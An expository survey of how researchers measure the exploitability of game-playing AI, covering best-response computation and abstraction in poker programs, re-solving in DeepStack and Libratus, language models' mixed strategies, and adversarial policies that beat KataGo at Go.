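The ordinary way to calculate how much the best opponent can win is to visit every position once. According to Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, two-player limit hold'em has $9.17 \times 10^{17}$ positions, and visiting them all at three billion per second would take ten years. Their method cuts this to about a day and still gives an exact answer.

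Johanson and colleagues' main change was to organise the work by what an onlooker can see, which is the bets and the shared cards. At each public position, a player may hold any of up to 1,326 private hands. The ordinary calculation looks up the opponent's probabilities again for every hand the responder might hold. One lookup is enough, because the opponent can't see the responder's hand and the probabilities are therefore the same each time. They estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

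Comparing every pair of hands at the end of a deal also takes time, because with five shared cards on the table each player can have 1,081 different hands, which makes over a million pairs. Johanson and colleagues instead sort the hands by strength. For each of the responder's hands, the program then needs only the total probabilities of the opponent's weaker and stronger hands, which it updates as it moves up the list. From these totals it subtracts the probability of hands that contain one of the responder's own cards. This was 7.7 times faster than comparing every pair.

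When suits are interchangeable, the program can also calculate one case and count it several times. Before any shared cards appear, for example, a two of hearts is worth as much as a two of spades. This makes the tree of public positions 21.5 times smaller, provided that the strategy under test also treats such cards alike. The smaller tree splits into 24,570 independent parts that take about 4.5 minutes each, or just over a day in total on 72 processors.

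### Competition programs and what their matches showed

Johanson and colleagues tested programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with permission from the programs' creators. The table compares each program's exploitability with its result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entry, in mbb/g.

| Program | Exploitability | Result against Rockhopper |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 135 | −3 ± 2 |
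| Hyperborean.TBR | 141 | −1 ± 4 |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 ± 2 |
| Rockhopper | 300 | |
| GS6.IRO | 318 | −37 ± 6 |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 ± 2 |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 ± 5 |

All seven are less exploitable than a player who always folds (750 mbb/g) or always calls (1,163 mbb/g). But even the least exploitable could lose more than two and a half times the 50 mbb/g that professionals aim to win.

The two ways of ranking give different orders. Rockhopper beat Hyperborean.IRO, although Rockhopper is more than twice as exploitable. PULPO is more exploitable than GS6.IRO but lost much less to Rockhopper, and it won a separate event that ranked entrants by their total winnings. PULPO's designers had accepted higher exploitability in exchange for better results against weak opponents.

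The match results and the exploitability figures are both correct, but they measure play against different opponents. Rockhopper played its own fixed strategy and did not search for Hyperborean's worst mistakes. A best response is calculated with knowledge of every probability in the strategy it attacks. Johanson and colleagues think an opponent without that knowledge is unlikely to win the full 135 from Hyperborean.

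Wins over people are no better a guide to exploitability. In 2008, the program Polaris beat professional players at limit hold'em. Johanson and colleagues found that each of its five component strategies had an exploitability between 227 and 264 mbb/g. To exploit those weaknesses, the professionals would have had to find them during the match.

### Local best response

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any number of their remaining chips, and the competition's version has over $10^{160}$ decision points, far too many to calculate exploitability exactly. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) proposed a way to find a lower bound on exploitability with little computation. The method, local best response (LBR), tracks the probability that the program under test holds each of the 1,326 possible hands. After each of the program's actions, LBR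 queries how often the program would have taken that action with each hand, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

To choose its own action, LBR looks one step ahead. It assumes that the opponent either folds immediately or stays in, and that nobody bets again afterwards. If the pot holds $P$ chips and LBR must add $c$ to stay in, the values of calling and of raising by $a$ are

$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1-w)c$$

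$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\big[w'(P+a) - (1-w')(c+a)\big]$$

Here $w$ is LBR's chance of having the better hand at the end, $f$ is the probability that the opponent folds to the raise, and $w'$ is LBR's chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. If LBR folds, the value is 0.

For example, suppose the pot holds 10 chips, and LBR has nothing to call and a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 4 chips. If LBR bets 10 chips, the opponent folds 60% of the time, and LBR wins 25% of the time against the hands that don't fold. Betting is worth $6 + 0.4 \times (5 - 7.5) = 5$ chips, so LBR bets.

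Local best response (LBR) follows the rules of poker and can't see the program's cards, so on average it can't win more than a true best response. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error. LBR needs the probability that the program takes each action with every possible hand, which an ordinary opponent would not have.

Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs. Their best result against each was over 3,000 mbb/g, and they concluded with 97.5% confidence that each program's exploitability exceeds 3,180 mbb/g. Each program would lose at most a quarter as much to its worst-case opponent if it folded every hand. The programs had trained on smaller versions of the game, and most of the losses come from how those versions grouped different cards together.

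The same method gave very different figures depending on which actions LBR could use:

| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fold or call in every round | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| 56 bet sizes in every round | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds only | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

LBR won far more when it had to wait before betting. With all 56 bets available from the start, it bets as soon as a bet looks profitable, before it has learned much about the opponent's hand, and drives the opponent out of pots that would have grown. Against the 2013 Hyperborean, it did better with no bets than with 56 bet sizes in every round. Someone who had tested only the setting in the middle row would have concluded that three of the four programs might be about as safe as folding.

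LBR can even lose. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguishes every hand but considers only pot-sized and all-in bets. When they restricted the opponent to the same bets, a true best response won 90 mbb/g from the program, while LBR lost 536 mbb/g. A negative lower bound is uninformative, since a best response can always at least break even over both seats. When LBR could use other bet sizes, it won 2,403 mbb/g from the same program.

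Act1 had the smallest lower bound on exploitability of the four competition programs, although Slumbot had beaten it in the 2016 competition. Lisý and Bowling call Act1 the least exploitable in their experiments, but this ranking is less certain than Johanson and colleagues' ranking of limit programs, because a best response might exploit a weakness in Act1 that LBR misses.

### Learned best responses

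LBR relies on a rule of thumb written for poker. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) replaces it with learning. The agent stays fixed, as the opponent does in PSRO, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train an exploiter against it. The exploiter searches ahead from its current position, guided by a neural network that estimates the value of positions and suggests moves. Before each simulated line of play, it samples the hidden cards with the probabilities that the agent's strategy implies, so it doesn't use cards it couldn't see. The results of the games then train the network.

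Timbers and colleagues tested the method on strategies whose exploitability they could calculate. Each figure below is the sum of the opponent's winnings from the two seats, in chips for Leduc poker and in big blinds for hold'em.

| Game and strategy | Exact best response | Learned exploiter | LBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, random actions | 4.74 | 4.07 | |
| Leduc, trained by A2C | 4.78 | 4.46 | |
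| hold'em, always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| hold'em, always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| hold'em, random actions | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

(Timbers and colleagues describe the hold'em game as no-limit in one place and limit in another. The exact figure for always calling is twice the 1.163 big blinds that Johanson and colleagues computed for limit hold'em, so the numbers appear to be for limit.)

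The learned exploiter found nearly all of the weakness in a random player, while LBR found about two thirds. Against a player who always calls, which is one of the simplest strategies in poker, the learned exploiter missed 31% of the available winnings. LBR did better there because it assumes that the opponent will keep calling. Since both methods give lower bounds on exploitability, a tester can run both and keep the larger figure.

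A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, produced an agent in Leduc poker that was slightly more exploitable than random play. A match would not have shown how weak the agent was. A near-equilibrium strategy from CFR+ won 0.72 chips per hand from it, which Timbers and colleagues put at 30% of what the best opponent could win. Equilibrium strategies, like playing each move a third of the time in rock-paper-scissors, are poor at exploiting an opponent's mistakes.

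An exploiter's failure to beat an agent can be weak evidence that the agent is unbeatable, as an experiment in chess shows. Timbers and colleagues trained a version of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by self-play, and attacked saved copies of it. The exploiter learned to beat the copy saved after 50,000 training steps but none saved at 100,000 steps or later. The researchers think it had nothing to learn from because it never won a game against the later copies. The full agent was beatable, though, since it could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. In Go, the same method did find a way to win.

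In games like chess, where nothing is hidden and a player can always choose the same move in a given position, exploitability is a crude measure. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line of play is exactly as exploitable as a player who always resigns. They suggest looking at how much training the exploiter needs. This also depends on the exploiter's design and the computing power available. Their chess and Go experiments used 68 Google TPU chips for a day.

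An exact calculation is better where feasible. In Leduc poker, it takes 30 microseconds, while the learned exploiter takes 150 seconds and usually finds a smaller gain. *NashPG* (2025) reports exact exploitability in Kuhn and Leduc poker, and trains a new exploiter from scratch against each saved strategy in larger games. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also trains responses to its agents, and gives the agents up to 25% more training if the responses gain more than 0.05. It acknowledges that a limited search and a limited number of test games cannot certify an approximate equilibrium.

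### What an agent risks by exploiting others

Exploitability measures how much safety an agent gives up when it departs from equilibrium to win more from weak opponents, but researchers often use match results instead. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) tests such an agent against an equilibrium strategy, on the reasoning that a competent player should hold its own there. *StratFormer* uses a similar test for an agent that plays Leduc poker.

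The StratFormer agent keeps running statistics of how often its opponent folds, calls and raises in different situations, and learns to predict the opponent's next action. It then trains toward a mix of the equilibrium strategy and the best response to the current opponent. The equilibrium strategy gets a weight of 0.35 against an opponent with no weaknesses, and the weight falls to zero once the opponent's exploitability reaches 0.40 big blinds per hand.

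Andy Caen and his co-authors tested the agent against 12 opponents that it had not met in training. They made these opponents by distorting the equilibrium strategy, for example toward too much raising or too much folding. On average, the agent won 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium strategy won on the same deals.

Most of this gain came from one extremely aggressive opponent with an exploitability of 1.26, against which the agent gained 0.821. The average gain against the other eleven was 0.041. Against an opponent that called somewhat too often, the agent did 0.171 worse than the equilibrium strategy, apparently because it bluffed too much against an opponent that rarely folded.

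Against the equilibrium strategy, the agent did 0.050 worse than equilibrium play. The paper describes this as near-equilibrium safety, but the figure is another lower bound on how much the best opponent could win. In rock-paper-scissors, even a player who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, though that player loses every round to someone who always plays paper. Leduc poker is small enough to compute exact best responses, and Caen and colleagues did so for the 12 test opponents, but they report none for their own agent.

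Computing a best response to the agent would be harder, because the agent's play depends on earlier hands. It would have to plan over a whole match, perhaps by raising constantly until the agent adjusts and then switching strategy. The paper tests only opponents with fixed strategies and leaves those that change strategy to future work. The agent's exploitability therefore remains unknown, as does how much of it the agent took on for its 0.106 gain.

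### Language models at poker

Large language models have no table of probabilities that a tester can read, so most evaluations of their poker use matches. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) had models play Leduc and limit hold'em against conventional programs. CFR+ beat all the models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini. Some of the larger models were competitive with or beat programs that do not approximate an equilibrium.

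Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, tested newer models at no-limit hold'em against a near-equilibrium program owned by their employer, which sells poker training software. Each model played 5,000 hands, and a statistical correction removed much of the luck. GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting did best, losing 160 mbb/g. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 204 and GPT-4 lost 1,362. A player who folded every hand lost 646 rather than 750, presumably because the program sometimes folded first.

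The decline from 1,362 to 160 took less than three years. However, as Provost and colleagues explain, a match against a fixed near-equilibrium opponent reveals only some mistakes. It penalises a player for taking an action that loses money against perfect play, but not for taking reasonable actions at the wrong frequencies, since those actions all earn the same against an equilibrium strategy. An opponent who adapts could exploit both kinds of mistake.

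Provost and colleagues found signs of wrong frequencies. When GPT-5.3 faced a raise before any shared cards appeared, it raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost all the others, so an opponent could infer from a second raise that it held one of those best hands. Provost and colleagues judge the models "likely highly exploitable" but did not measure this, so 160 mbb/g is only an estimate of the least that a best response could win.

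A measurement does exist for a much smaller game. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a version of matching pennies with these payoffs (Row's first):

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| top | $ku$, $u$ | $u$, $2u$ |
| bottom | $u$, $2u$ | $2u$, $u$ |

Here $u$ is a sum of money and $k$ is 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, Row plays top half the time whatever $k$ is, because that leaves Column indifferent. Raising Row's prize for top-left should change only Column's play.

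The models responded to the prize instead. When $k$ was 8 and they reasoned before answering, all six played top as Row in at least 95% of their replies, about as often as human subjects did in an earlier experiment. If Row plays top 95% of the time, Column can earn $1.95u$ by always playing right, which is 30% more than the equilibrium payoff of $1.5u$.

Many of the models worked out the equilibrium but didn't play it. Foster read a sample of replies, and all 48 from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku (as Column) computed the right mixture, then argued for a single action. One reply said the model should be flipping a coin, then added "But since I have to pick one," and chose top.

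Foster then gave the models a tool that returns random numbers and estimated how much an opponent could still win. He split each prompt's replies into two halves, found the best response to one half, and measured its winnings against the other, so that chance patterns would not count as weaknesses. Against Haiku and Luna, the opponent's gain was indistinguishable from zero. Against the other four, it was between about 4% and 14% of the opponent's equilibrium payoff. Gemma 4, one of these four, used the tool in 98% of its decisions when $k$ was 2 but in only 7% when $k$ was 4 or 8.

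How much the best opponent can win also depends on what it knows. When $k$ was 2 and the models had no tool, they almost always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Foster had listed each action first equally often, so the models' overall frequencies were close to the equilibrium. An opponent that saw only those frequencies would find little to exploit, but one that knew the order in the prompt could win almost every round.

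## Poker agents trained on a simplified game

The four no-limit programs that lost over 3,000 mbb/g to local best response had trained on smaller versions of the game, where their play may have been close to perfect. No-limit hold'em is far too large to solve with CFR, so designers build a smaller game, called an abstraction, and solve that instead. During play, the program translates its decisions back into legal moves in the full game. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) calls this the Abstraction-Solving-Translation procedure. Even if the solving is exact, the other two steps can leave a program open to exploitation.

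### How designers shrink the game

A designer can merge information sets, so that the program plays several hands in the same way, or remove some of the available actions.

To merge hands, designers need a measure of similarity. Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009), in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, score a hand by averaging the square of its final chance of winning over all the possible remaining cards. Squaring favours hands with potential. A hand certain to end up with an even chance scores 1/4, while a hand equally likely to turn out unbeatable or worthless scores 1/2. They then sort the hands by score and cut the list into groups of equal size. Their program has 169 groups before any shared cards appear, one for every distinct starting hand, and 64 after the first three shared cards. It splits each group into eight at each of the last two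 cards.

Later programs used far more groups. *Hierarchical Abstraction, Distributed Equilibrium Computation, and Post-Processing* (Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) describes the method behind Tartanian7, which won the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The method first sorts the 1,755 distinct sets of three shared cards into 60 clusters, then groups the private hands separately within each cluster. The program is also allowed to forget distinctions that no longer matter, such as whether a low side card was a three or a four. CFR has no general guarantee for programs that forget, but they have consistently beaten programs that remember everything.

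The usual way to simplify the betting is to allow only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. A player in the real game can have hundreds of options. Schnizlein and colleagues estimated that the no-limit game of the time had about $10^{71}$ positions, while the best algorithms could solve games with about $10^{12}$.

### Unexploitable in training, exploitable at the table

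Rock-paper-scissors without paper is an extreme example of an abstraction. Rock never loses in this smaller game, so always playing rock has an exploitability of 0 there and 1 in the real game. Neither copy of the program could play paper in training, so neither recorded a regret that would have discouraged rock. Similarly, if a poker program plays two merged hands alike when it should play them differently, its training opponent cannot take full advantage, because the abstraction limits that opponent too.

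Designers long assumed that this problem would shrink as computers allowed more detailed abstractions. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues tested this assumption in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (2009) using Leduc poker, where they could compute exploitability exactly. The deck has two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player gets one private card, one shared card appears after a round of betting, and a second round follows. A player whose card matches the shared card wins. Otherwise, the higher card wins.

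They solved the game with different limits on what each player could distinguish, then measured how much an opponent playing the full game could win against the first player's strategy. Players learn only whether the shared card pairs their own, except in the "everything" row and column. Figures are in thousandths of a small bet, and a small bet is two chips.

| What the trained player distinguishes | Opponent merges all three ranks | Opponent separates the king | Opponent separates all ranks | Opponent distinguishes everything |
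|---|---|---|---|---|
| no ranks | 755.8 | | | 219.3 |
| king from the rest | | 272.2 | 274.1 | 69.0 |
| all three ranks | | 401.3 | 359.9 | 55.2 |
| everything | 459.5 | 348.9 | 491.0 | 0 |

When both players could tell only kings from other cards, the resulting strategies had an exploitability of 272.2. Letting both also tell queens from jacks raised this to 359.9. Even the least exploitable equilibrium Waugh and colleagues found in the finer game had an exploitability of 357.7, so the solver's choice of equilibrium explains little of the increase.

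The last column falls steadily as the trained player gets more information, but the bottom row has no such order. In this game, limits on the training opponent did more damage than severe limits on the agent. A player that saw everything but trained against an opponent who distinguished only the ranks was exploitable for 491.0, more than twice the 219.3 for a player that trained against an unrestricted opponent but did not know its own card until the shared card arrived.

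Restricting bets gave similar results in a no-limit version of Leduc poker. When both players could bet only by going all-in, exploitability was 238.0 thousandths of a bet. Adding a pot-sized bet raised it to 373.3, and adding half-pot and double-pot bets as well lowered it to 94.0. A player who could bet only by going all-in, but who trained against an opponent with every bet size, had an exploitability of 5.7.

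### Why more detail can make a strategy worse

Waugh and colleagues explain the effect with a small game. Row receives these amounts from Column:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose Row trains against a Column who is missing some of these actions.

| Column's actions in training | Row's probability of playing B | Row's expected payoff in training | Row's worst payoff in the full game | Exploitability |
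|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | anything from 5/8 to 1 | 7 | 3.75 to 5.33 | 0 to 1.58 |
| a, b, c | 6/11 | 6.36 | 3.27 | 2.06 |
| a, b, c, d | 8/9 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 0 |

When Column has only a and b, Row may find its optimal strategy, since 8/9 lies within the range. Adding c makes Row play A more often, because A earns 8 against c and B earns only 5. Column's best response to A is d, against which A earns 0, but the simplified game still leaves d out.

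Adding actions for Row can do the same. If Row has only B and Column has only c, Row earns 5 in training and at least 5 in the full game. If Row also has A, it learns to exploit Column's restriction to c by playing A, which earns 8 in training but 0 against d in the full game.

None of this can happen if Row trains against an opponent that plays the full game. Row then finds the strategy with the best worst-case payoff among those it can express, so giving it more strategies cannot lower that payoff. Waugh and colleagues prove this, but add that solving a large poker game with even one unrestricted player was typically infeasible.

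### Training past the best point

In full limit hold'em, finer abstractions did generally produce less exploitable programs, but training longer on the same abstraction could make a program more exploitable. Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012) call this overfitting in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*. They ran CFR on an abstraction with 57 million information sets and measured how exploitable its strategies were in both the abstraction and the real game during training. Exploitability kept falling in the abstraction, but in the real game it fell to 277 mbb/g after 45 minutes and then rose to 305. With a different abstraction of almost the same size, real-game exploitability fell to 241 and then rose to 289.

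A designer who watched only the first measurement would have kept training and made the program worse. Brown and colleagues reduce the damage after training by rounding the program's probabilities, so that it drops actions it would rarely choose. They group similar bets before rounding. Otherwise, a program that folds 40% of the time and bets half the pot or the full pot 30% of the time each would always fold, even though it originally bet 60% of the time.

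### CFR-BR: an opponent that plays the full game

Johanson and colleagues trained against an unrestricted opponent without storing that opponent's strategy, which would have taken 140 terabytes. In their algorithm, CFR-BR, one player learns by CFR within the abstraction while the other plays a best response in the full game to the first player's current strategy.

The argument that low regret gives low exploitability still applies. A best response earns at least as much in every round as any fixed strategy would, so the opponent never has positive regret. If $S$ is the set of strategies that the abstraction can express, and $R_1$ is the learner's average regret compared with the best of them, then

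$$\min_{\sigma_2} u(\bar\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \ \ge\ \max_{\sigma_1 \in S}\, \min_{\sigma_2} u(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) - R_1$$

The left side is what the learner's average strategy earns against its worst-case opponent in the full game. As $R_1$ shrinks, this approaches the highest payoff that any strategy in $S$ can guarantee.

Computing a complete best response in every iteration would take far too long. Johanson and colleagues therefore split the game after the second betting round. In the first two rounds, the opponent learns by CFR and distinguishes between all hands. In each iteration, the program draws the next shared card, computes an exact best response for the rest of that hand, and discards that response. With 48 processors, the opponent needs about one gigabyte of memory.

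| Abstraction | Information sets | Exploitability with CFR (mbb/g) | Exploitability with CFR-BR (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 groups per round | 57 million | 305 | 93 |
| 9,000 groups per round, with forgetting | 57 million | 289 | 61 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 5.8 billion | 104 | 41 |

The programs in each row can express the same strategies, so the difference in exploitability comes entirely from the training opponent. Even an abstraction with only two groups per round, whose strategy fits on a floppy disk, produced an exploitability of 218 mbb/g, lower than that of five of the seven competition programs from 2010.

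The less exploitable programs did not win more matches. CFR-BR's strategies lost to CFR's from the same abstraction by 17 to 26 mbb/g, and lost to the stronger Hyperborean by more than CFR's did. A CFR strategy is an equilibrium of the abstraction, so no other strategy in the abstraction beats it on average. CFR-BR gives up some winnings within the abstraction to protect itself against opponents outside it, but none of the programs it played in these matches was searching for the weaknesses it protects against.

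### Bets outside the abstraction

In no-limit poker, a program has to respond to bets that never occurred in its training. The common solution was to treat each one as the nearest bet it knew, measured by ratio. If the program knows bets of 100 and 900 chips, the dividing line is 300, so it responds to a bet of 299 as if it were 100.

An opponent can profit from this without knowing anything else about the program's strategy. Suppose the program treats every bet between half the pot and one and a half times the pot as a pot-sized bet. In the last round, a bluff of $x$ times the pot breaks even if called with probability $1/(1+x)$, so the program calls a pot-sized bet half the time. An opponent who bluffs with half the pot therefore wins the pot half the time and loses half a pot otherwise, for an average gain of a quarter of the pot, compared with nothing from a pot-sized bluff. With an unbeatable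 hand, the opponent can bet one and a half times the pot and win 1.75 pots on average, compared with 1.5 from a pot-sized bet.

Schnizlein and colleagues developed a method that estimates, with high accuracy and within 100 hands, which bets a program treats alike. Badly grouped bets are easier to exploit than badly grouped cards because an opponent can choose its bet size in every hand but can't control which cards it gets. Despite this weakness, a program with their card groups beat every entrant from the 2007 no-limit competition.

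Their remedy is to choose at random between the known bets on either side, with probabilities that depend on how close each one is, and they report that this significantly reduces exploitability. Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, objected that the earlier mappings were heuristics without theoretical justification. Their pseudo-harmonic mapping treats a bet of $x$ pots, between known sizes $a$ and $b$, as the smaller size $a$ with probability

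$$f(x) = \frac{(b-x)(1+a)}{(b-a)(1+x)}$$

This makes the program call with overall probability $1/(1+x)$, so a last-round bluff of any size between $a$ and $b$ breaks even. For example, suppose the known sizes are half the pot and the full pot, and the opponent bets three quarters of the pot. Then $f$ is 3/7, so the program treats the bet as half-pot with probability 3/7 and as pot-sized with probability 4/7. It calls half-pot bets 2/3 of the time and pot-sized bets 1/2 of the time, so it calls this one with probability $\tfrac37 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac47 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac47$, which is $1/1.75$.

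No mapping corrects the program's error about the size of the pot. If the program calls a bet of one and a half times the pot in an early round and treats it as a pot-sized bet, the real pot becomes four times its earlier size, but the program continues as if it had tripled.

### Solving the rest of the hand during play

Once a hand is under way, the rest of the game is much smaller, so a program can solve it again with the actual pot, the actual shared cards and finer groups of hands. Chess programs do something similar when they search ahead from the current position. With hidden cards, however, this can produce highly exploitable strategies in some games, as Ganzfried and Sandholm proved in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*.

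Rock-paper-scissors shows how re-solving part of a game can make a player exploitable. Player 1 writes down a gesture and hides it, and then player 2 chooses. Player 2 planned to play each gesture with probability 1/3, but decides to solve its own part of the game again. The obvious method assumes that player 1 followed the equilibrium, so each hidden gesture has probability 1/3. Every reply to that mixture earns 0, so the solver may return "always rock". This is a correct solution under that assumption, but it raises player 2's exploitability from 0 to 1.

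The new strategy therefore needs a constraint. For every hidden position that the opponent could be in when the re-solved part begins, the new strategy must allow the opponent's best response no more than the old strategy did:

$$v_2(I;\, \sigma_1') \le v_2(I;\, \sigma_1) \quad \text{for every such } I$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the program's old strategy, $\sigma_1'$ is the new one, and $v_2(I;\,\cdot)$ is the opponent's best-response value at information set $I$. If the condition holds, re-solving cannot increase the program's exploitability, because an opponent earns the same as before by avoiding this part of the game and no more than before by entering it. In the example, every hidden gesture was worth 0 against equal thirds. Any other mixture gives at least one gesture a positive payoff, so only equal thirds satisfies the condition.

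A solver can enforce the condition by adding one decision at the start of the re-solved part. For each hidden position, the opponent may take its old value and stop, or play on. If a candidate strategy would give the opponent more than the old value in some hidden position, the opponent plays on from that position and the solver records a loss. The opponent therefore acts as an exploiter that chooses which hidden positions to bring into the re-solved part.

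The old values matter because they contain the information the solver needs about the rest of the game. Suppose only player 1 sees how a coin lands, and may either sell it or play on. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses the side, and player 1 wins $1 for a wrong guess and loses $1 for a right one. Selling heads earns 50 cents, and selling tails costs 50 cents. If player 2 guesses heads with probability $q$, playing on is worth $1-2q$ to player 1 with heads and $2q-1$ with tails. Selling is at least as good as playing on for both sides only if $q = 1/4$. If the two prices are swapped, the right $q$ is 3/4. Player 2's strategy in the guessing game therefore has to depend on the sale prices, even though player 2 only guesses when player 1 doesn't sell.

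### DeepStack and Libratus

DeepStack in late 2016 and Libratus soon afterwards beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, and both used re-solving.

*Time and Space* (Burch, 2017) presents DeepStack's method, continual re-solving, as a counterpart to the look-ahead search of chess programs. DeepStack never stores a strategy for the whole game. From one decision to the next, it keeps only the probability that it holds each hand, given its own past actions, and a value for each hand the opponent might hold. At every turn it solves a section of the game starting from the current position, using the opponent's hand values in the safety condition. Where the section ends, a neural network estimates the values that a full calculation would have given.

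DeepStack starts each new calculation from the real pot, so it doesn't need to translate the opponent's bet, though it still considers only a few bet sizes for the moves ahead. Moravčík and colleagues proved that its exploitability is at most $k_1\varepsilon + k_2/\sqrt{T}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the network's values, $T$ is the number of CFR iterations, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. More iterations shrink only the second term, so the guarantee still depends on the network's accuracy.

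DeepStack played about 45,000 hands against 33 professionals and won 492 mbb/g, almost ten times the margin that professionals consider sizable. Local best response, which had won thousands of mbb/g from the older programs, lost to DeepStack with every set of bets that Moravčík and colleagues tried. This is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the older programs' worst weaknesses. It doesn't set an upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability, because local best response can lose even to an exploitable program.

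Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, started from a stored strategy for a large abstraction of the game. In the later betting rounds it re-solved the rest of the hand in finer detail, and if the opponent then made a bet its solution didn't include, it solved again with that exact bet added. In the early rounds it still had to translate such bets into ones in the abstraction. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four leading human specialists and won by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand (147 mbb/g).

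Each night between sessions, Libratus looked for early bets that its opponents had made often and that were far from any size in its stored strategy, then computed responses and added them. The professionals were searching for weaknesses in its play, so their bets indicated where translating unfamiliar sizes into stored ones might be hurting it most. Libratus used this information to repair its own strategy, not to exploit the professionals' habits. The repairs covered only sizes the professionals had used, so a size none of them tried could have remained a weakness after the match.

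### Re-solving on a desktop machine

Libratus used a supercomputer while it played, but by May 2026 *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* had reported results from a single desktop machine. Its program completes an iteration of CFR in about 50 milliseconds on a section of no-limit hold'em with over a billion positions, which allows around a hundred iterations in five seconds. After the first shared cards appear, the program runs 3.3 to 3.4 times faster on five processor threads and a graphics processor than on a single thread. In the same amount of time, it produced strategies about one-seventh as exploitable as those from PokerRL, an open-source solver.

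Much of the reduction in work comes from a pruning method that Li and Huang published in 2025. Several neural networks estimate the value of each action before the solver starts. If the most optimistic estimate for one action is below the most pessimistic estimate for another, the solver drops the first. Li and Huang report that this cuts the computation by up to a factor of 100. The pruning is safe only if each action's true value lies between its lowest and highest estimates.

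The 2026 program could group similar hands, but in the reported experiments it merged only strategically identical ones, which loses no accuracy. It still uses a fixed list of bet sizes, and the paper describes some such list as necessary in no-limit hold'em. The opponent in its calculations therefore still cannot make most of the bets a real opponent could.

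## Go programs and opponents trained to beat them

A poker program trained on a simplified game never encounters most of the moves a real opponent could make. Programs for the board game Go don't have this problem. Both players see the whole board, and in self-play each copy of the program can make any legal move. The best Go programs play better than any human, but researchers have trained an opponent that loses to amateurs and still beats one of these programs in over 97% of games.

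In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

### How KataGo learns

KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each next move and an estimate of who will win. A search then tries the promising moves, applies the network to the positions they lead to, and continues from there. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move.

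In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains why self-play improves the program. The network plays better with search than alone, so KataGo plays many games against itself with search, and the network learns to predict the moves the search preferred and the winner of each game. A better network then makes the next round of search stronger.

This loop does not search for a best response to KataGo. Both sides use the same network, so if it misjudges some kind of position, both make the same mistake. Training corrects the mistake only if one side happens to win by playing such positions properly.

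### An exploiter for a frozen program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained exploiters, which they call adversarial policies, against fixed copies of KataGo. The exploiters learned by KataGo's method with two changes. They learned only from their own moves, since learning from KataGo's moves would have taught them to imitate KataGo. When searching ahead, they used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. They could query that network on any position but had no access to its parameters.

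A new exploiter would lose every game to the full program and learn little, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early version of KataGo with no search. Whenever the exploiter won often enough, they moved it to a later version or gave KataGo more search.

When KataGo seemed to be far ahead, it would pass, and the first exploiter would then pass too, which ended the game. The scoring rules gave KataGo no points for territory where the exploiter still had stones, so the exploiter won. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took the equivalent of about 20 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

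Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The first exploiter lost all 1,000 games against this version. They trained a second exploiter against it for 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of KataGo's computation, and it found a different weakness. This one also worked against KataGo without the new rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Exploiter's win rate | Games |
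|---|---|---|
| no search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

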